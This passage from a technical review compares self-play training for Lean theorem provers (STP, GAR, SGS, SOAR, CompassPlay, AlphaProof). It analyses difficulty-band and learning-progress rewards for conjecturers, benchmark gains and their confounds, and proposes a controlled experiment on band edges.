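4. The code discards the trained copies and restores the old student. If the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds one percentage point, it instead keeps one of the best group's copies as the new student.

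The idea of rewarding a teacher for a student's progress predates language-model self-play. In *Reinforcement Teaching*, Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022) trained a general policy for teaching other learning algorithms and used the student's learning progress to shape the policy's reward.

This reward doesn't need a definition of elegance, relevance or even difficulty. Groups of trivial or convoluted questions earn nothing because the student doesn't improve. But the measurement is coarse. One more correct answer from one of the four copies changes a group's reward by 1/256, or about 0.4 percentage points. *GASP* (2026) adds that the reward can be sparse or noisy when the targets are extremely hard. If no copy solves any of them, every group earns zero.

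Sundaram and colleagues tested SOAR on competition problems that a 3-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. For comparison, they trained other teachers the same way but with a difficulty reward, the ramp with a floor that GAR and SGS also use. They then trained fresh students on the hard problems together with questions from each teacher, and tested the students on held-out hard problems from the MATH and HARP collections.

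| Extra questions for the student | Pass@32 on MATH | Pass@32 on HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| From teachers with a difficulty reward | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| From SOAR's teachers | 19.1% | 11.2% |

One of the three teachers with a difficulty reward produced questions that led to little or no progress on any test set, and the students' MATH results had a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The difficulty reward also made the teachers' questions less varied. On a measure of how many distinct ideas a set of 128 questions contains, these teachers scored 10.8, compared with 34.9 for an untrained teacher and 32.0 and 34.7 for SOAR's teachers.

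This is direct evidence that a pass-rate reward can lose variety that a progress reward keeps. It applies only partly to theorem proving, because no proof assistant checked the teachers' answers, so a wrong recorded answer could make a question look hard. Sundaram and colleagues also averaged the difficulty reward over each group of 64, which makes it less precise than the separate score each statement receives in GAR or SGS.

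SOAR never shows its teacher the hard problems. In early experiments with seed questions in the prompt, the teacher often collapsed to copying them, as CompassPlay's conjecturer later did. Copying would be even more damaging if the teacher could see the test problems, because a student trained on them would improve on the test without learning much else. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models that tutor a simulated student. Whether a reward for learning gains favours teaching over giving the answer depends on how the gains are measured. The paper also warns that a tutor trained with one frozen student may adapt to that student's weaknesses, much as a conjecturer can adapt to one prover's.

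### Judges, targets and computation

The conditions differ most in what developers have to supply.

| Condition | Judge | Targets or reference problems | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP's lemma check and elegance filter | No | None | Very little |
| STP's reweighting | No | Unproved statements | Embeddings |
| SGS's prompt | No | Unsolved targets | Very little |
| SGS's Guide | A language model with a rubric | Unsolved targets | One judgement per statement |
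| CompassPlay in Lean | No | Solved targets and their proofs | Gradients for each eligible statement |
| SOAR | No | Hard problems with checkable answers | 16 short training runs per round |

STP's lemma check and elegance filter are the easiest to add to an existing system, but they only test the form of a statement and its proof. The Guide can take a statement's meaning into account, but this requires trusting a small model's judgment. CompassPlay and SOAR don't depend on a judgment of what a good exercise looks like. Of the two, only SOAR can measure progress on targets that nobody has solved, because it needs a way to check an answer rather than a proof to imitate. However, SOAR takes a lot of compute. Each run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours to train a model less than half the size of the provers in SGS.

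A judge can also estimate progress instead of elegance. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* tests this in Craftax, a survival game where skills build on one another. The method favours tasks on which the agent is already improving. It also uses a language model to estimate how much each task would help with later ones, and whether a task the agent rarely completes is likely to be worth practising. These estimates improved learning, most clearly when the agent had a single target. But the model made them in advance for a fixed list of goals, which a conjecturer doesn't have.

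Bailey and colleagues propose training the Guide on the results of self-play, for example by giving high scores to statements that soon led to a solution of their target. SGS already records which statements it wrote for each target and when the prover solved that target, so producing the labels would take almost no extra work. The labels would be noisy, though, because in every round the prover also practises on statements written for other targets, and any of those might have helped instead.

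## What full training runs show about the reward

STP, GAR and SGS all outperformed their baselines. But each system adds a difficulty band together with new statements to practise on, a conjecturer that learns, and further conditions such as SGS's Guide. How much of the improvement we can attribute to the band depends on what each comparison holds fixed.

### Solving more of the training problems

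STP and SGS both report a cumulative solve rate on the problems they train on. This is a reasonable test, because the developers don't supply proofs of those problems and Lean checks every proof the prover finds. The rate can only rise, though, so a prover that makes more attempts has an advantage.

STP proved 28.5% of the 89,221 statements in LeanWorkbook after generating 241 million proofs. The previous best was 13.2%, from InternLM2.5-StepProver, another group's expert-iteration system, which started from a different model and searched for proofs one step at a time. STP's starting model had also already trained on LeanWorkbook, so we can't attribute all of the doubling to self-play.

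Dong and Ma also ran expert iteration from STP's starting model, which is a fairer comparison. Expert iteration made 64 attempts per round at each unproved statement. STP made 32, and up to as many again at conjectures. STP proved more of the dataset for the same number of attempts. It also beat a stronger version of expert iteration that kept collecting new proofs of statements it had already proved.

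Many LeanWorkbook statements are unprovable. From their hand-checked sample, Dong and Ma estimate that between 38.7% and 68.5% of the dataset is provable. By that estimate, STP proved between 42% and 74% of the provable statements.

To evaluate SGS, Bailey and colleagues tuned three methods without a conjecturer and used the best, REINFORCE½, as the baseline. They measure computation in *generations*, or outputs sampled from the model. After 4 million generations, the baseline had not solved 1,346 of the 3,323 targets. SGS solved almost 10% of those, or about 130, in 8 million generations.

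The baseline's score on these 1,346 problems is zero by definition, and a second baseline run would probably solve a few of them by luck. SGS also made about 1,800 attempts at each target, compared with about 1,200 for the baseline. But it made steady progress on these problems from the start of the run, so the extra attempts don't explain the whole difference.

After 6.3 million generations, SGS's 7-billion-parameter prover had solved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts per problem. By then the smaller model had made roughly 1,500 attempts at each target and trained on its successes. The comparison helps gauge what the training achieved, but it doesn't mean the smaller model is the better prover in general.

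Bailey and colleagues also ran STP's published code on the same targets. STP led at first, but SGS overtook it at about 1 million generations. The two systems differ in their seeds, bands and quality conditions, and in how they train their provers. STP trains its prover with expert iteration, which tends to stall late in training, so this difference could explain some of SGS's lead.

### Fitted ceilings

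Solve rates were still rising when the SGS runs ended, so Bailey and colleagues estimated where each would level off. They fitted this curve to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R(C) is the cumulative solve rate after C generations, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. The curve is halfway from R₀ to A after C_mid generations, and B controls how sharply it rises. If R₀ is 40%, A is 67%, C_mid is 1 million and B is 1, the solve rate is 53.5% after 1 million generations, 61.6% after 4 million, and 64% after 8 million, which is still 3 points below the ceiling.

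In the fit, R₀ comes from the data and the other three numbers are chosen to minimise the squared error. The fit leaves out the first 100,000 generations, when solve rates rise unusually fast.

SGS's fitted ceiling is 67.1%, which Bailey and colleagues describe as 7% higher than the baseline's. The baseline had solved 59.5% of the targets after 4 million generations. If the 7% is in percentage points, the baseline's ceiling is about 60% and it would only ever solve about 20 more targets, but if it is a relative increase, the ceiling is about 63% and it would solve about 110 more.

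The gap is much larger than the 1.1-point spread from refitting the curve to random halves of the SGS data. Leaving out the last 30% of the data lowered the ceiling by only 1.6%. But both checks use a single run, so they don't measure how much the ceiling would vary between runs. They also assume the curve has the right shape.

SGS's *observed* solve rate passed the baseline's fitted ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. This result is stronger because it requires extrapolating only the baseline's solve rate.

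### Scores on other problems

STP and GAR also report results on the benchmarks MiniF2F-Test and ProofNet-Test, the latter with 186 problems. Each row compares a prover before and after training.

| System and starting model | Attempts per problem | MiniF2F-Test | ProofNet-Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP, from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT | 3,200 | 53.3% → 65.0% | 21.0% → 23.9% |
| GAR, from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 32 | 70.5% → 74.2% | 22.6% → 25.8% |
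| GAR, from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 32 | 77.9% → 80.3% | not reported |

STP's gain on MiniF2F is large, given that DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning had raised the same starting model only to 54.9%. However, STP's main run also trained on the MiniF2F and ProofNet validation problems, which resemble the test problems. A shorter run that used only LeanWorkbook reached 61.1% on MiniF2F and 23.1% on ProofNet, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the validation problems.

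Dong and Ma also tested whether the conjectures were useful as training data by running the final retraining with and without their proofs. With 128 attempts per problem, including the proofs raised the MiniF2F score from 58.3% to 61.2% and the ProofNet score from 17.4% to 19.5%.

The starting model scored 50.4% on MiniF2F with the same number of attempts. So about 8 of the 11 points gained remained when the final training data contained no conjectures. The conjecturer may have contributed more than the other 3 points, because practising on conjectures had helped the prover find many of the LeanWorkbook proofs.

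GAR's gains are smaller. With GAR, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved nine more problems on MiniF2F and six more on ProofNet. On PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems, the model solved 24 out of 660, up from 22.

The starting scores are also lower than those published elsewhere, because Wang and colleagues limited each answer to 16,384 tokens to save computation. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang et al., 2025) lists 75.6% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and 84.6% for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, also with 32 attempts. Both scores are higher than those of the GAR-trained versions. GAR could therefore have improved the scores partly by teaching the provers to finish within the limit.

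A control run is evidence against that explanation. Wang and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-V2-8B for three rounds on existing problems, with the same number of attempts but no conjecturer, and its score fell slightly, from 77.87% to 77.46%. If shorter answers were enough to produce GAR's gain, this run should have improved too, provided it used the same limit.

Luck in sampling proofs is also unlikely to explain the Goedel result. Lin and colleagues give an uncertainty of ±0.6 points for that model's score with 32 attempts. If that is a standard deviation and applies here, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85 points, and GAR's gain of 2.5 points is nearly three times as large. The calculation doesn't cover variation between training runs, which could be larger.

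### Separating the causes

The most informative comparisons change fewer parts of the system.

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STP and its own expert iteration | New statements, conjecturer training, band and filters | STP proves more |
| GAR and training on existing problems | New statements, conjecturer training and reward | 80.3% and 77.5% on MiniF2F |
| GAR with a trained and a frozen conjecturer | Conjecturer training | 80.3% and 77.9% on MiniF2F |
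| SGS with a frozen conjecturer and with none | New statements | Frozen conjecturer does better |
| SGS without the Guide and SGS with a frozen conjecturer | Conjecturer training on the difficulty reward | Training does better |
| SGS with and without the Guide | The Guide's scores | Guide does slightly better |
| CompassPlay and a difficulty reward in Lean | Size of the reward inside the band | CompassPlay solves 21 more targets |

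New statements from a frozen conjecturer helped the prover in SGS but not in GAR. This may be partly due to how the conjecturer gets its ideas. When Wang and colleagues had GAR's conjecturer rewrite a single problem to make it harder, instead of combining two, the prover scored 75.4%, solving six fewer problems than the starting model. Combining and rewriting therefore differed by 12 problems, twice the difference between a trained and a frozen conjecturer.

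The fifth row is the clearest test of the difficulty reward, because both SGS conjecturers saw the unsolved targets and neither received Guide scores. The better result therefore came from training on the reward.

The comparison with a frozen conjecturer doesn't show that the band was responsible for the improvement, because it doesn't separate the benefit of choosing statements of the right difficulty from the benefit of formatting them correctly. A frozen conjecturer would have kept getting the format wrong about half the time, whereas training taught it the correct format. Almost any reward that excludes unusable outputs would have fixed the formatting, including a plain reward for provability.

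*CompassPlay* changes only the reward in its Lean system, but every reward it tests there uses SGS's eligibility rule. The experiment therefore compares ways of ranking statements within one band, and can't show the effect of changing or removing the band.

Almost all these results also come from single training runs. This weakens the evidence most for small differences, such as the Guide's advantage or CompassPlay's 21 targets.

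### The missing experiment

No published experiment in theorem proving appears to vary only the edges of the band. Florensa and colleagues found that the exact edges hardly mattered for their robots, but that result may not carry over to theorems.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) studies a closer case, self-play on programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness. A proposer model writes specifications, and a solver tries to write programs that provably meet them. The proposer's prompt contains earlier specifications, labelled by their difficulty for the latest solver, and an instruction to write a new one of a chosen difficulty. Removing the difficulty labels lowered the solver's results by 5.6% on average over five runs.

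This supports adjusting difficulty to the solver, but through a prompt rather than a reward. The labels also controlled difficulty only loosely. Specifications meant to be easy had an average pass rate of 0.55, and those meant to be hard averaged 0.36. The standard deviation for the easy ones was 0.47, close to the maximum possible 0.50, so most of them must have had pass rates near 0 or 1.

A direct test in Lean could train the same conjecturer with four different windows, using 32 attempts per statement:

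- any pass rate above 0, with no upper edge
- above 0 and up to 3/4
- above 0 and up to 1/4, as in STP
- from 1/8 to 1/4, which excludes statements with only a few successes

Everything else would stay the same, including the seeds, the quality conditions and the filter that chooses proofs for the prover. The conjecturer should also train on the same number of statements per round in each version, which the code could ensure by drawing an equal number at random from each window. Otherwise a wide window would give it more training data than a narrow one, and the experiment would again mix two causes.

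The version with no upper edge would be the most informative. The main argument for a difficulty band is that a conjecturer rewarded for provability drifts towards trivial statements, but no comparison in the table includes a conjecturer trained that way. If that version did as well as the others, the prover's own filter might handle easy statements well enough. If its conjecturer soon wrote only variations on 17 + 18 = 35, that would be direct evidence for the upper edge.

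The GPU time needed to compare all four versions isn't prohibitive. Wang and colleagues needed about 140 hours on H100 GPUs to train each GAR model. At that scale, three runs of each version would take about 1,700 hours, a little over a third of the GPU time that *CompassPlay* reports for its one Lean run with a difficulty reward. But runs as short as GAR's could miss failures that appear late in training, like the convoluted statements that SGS's conjecturer wrote without the Guide.

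### The strongest provers

By late 2026, MiniF2F no longer distinguishes the best systems. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) call it saturated and cite a Seed-Prover score of 99.6%, or all but one of the 244 problems. PutnamBench was further from saturated in 2025. According to Lin and colleagues, Seed-Prover had solved 331 of its problems, Goedel-Prover-V2 86 and STP 8, though Seed-Prover probably used far more computation per problem.

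Goedel-Prover-V2 trains on generated problems but doesn't train a conjecturer with a difficulty reward. Its developers prompt a general language model, Qwen3-32B, to write a simpler version of a problem that the prover hasn't solved, or a harder version of one it has. Another language-model check removes problems that look trivial and replaces false statements with their negations. The prompts therefore partly serve the purpose of a difficulty band's upper and lower limits, but without measuring the new problem's pass rate. During reinforcement learning, the developers measure pass rates and train the prover only on problems with a rate above 0 and up to 0.75.

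AlphaProof uses generated problems for a different purpose. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a procedure for problems that an extensive search has failed to solve:

1. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as simplifications and generalisations.
2. The prover tries to prove or disprove them, and Lean checks the results.
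3. The prover trains on what it finds, which adapts it to this particular problem.
4. It keeps returning to the original problem as it improves.

This raised the solve rate on two sets of competition problems by 15 percentage points compared with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's TPU chips. It also used far more computation, hundreds of TPU-days per problem. Bailey and colleagues describe the variant generator as a fixed Gemini model, so the gain didn't require a conjecturer that learns from the prover's pass rate.

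AlphaProof has something like a difficulty band in its *matchmaker*, the component that decides which problems the prover attempts. Kripner and Straka explain that it gives less weight to problems the prover has proved many times in a row and to problems it has never proved. In the main training run, a problem between these extremes has ten times the weight of an undecided one and a thousand times the weight of one the prover has mastered. The matchmaker only chooses among existing problems, so it can't train the generator to write better ones. Hubert and colleagues found that the results also depended on the quality and number of the variants, so a generator that learned from the prover's progress might improve the results further.
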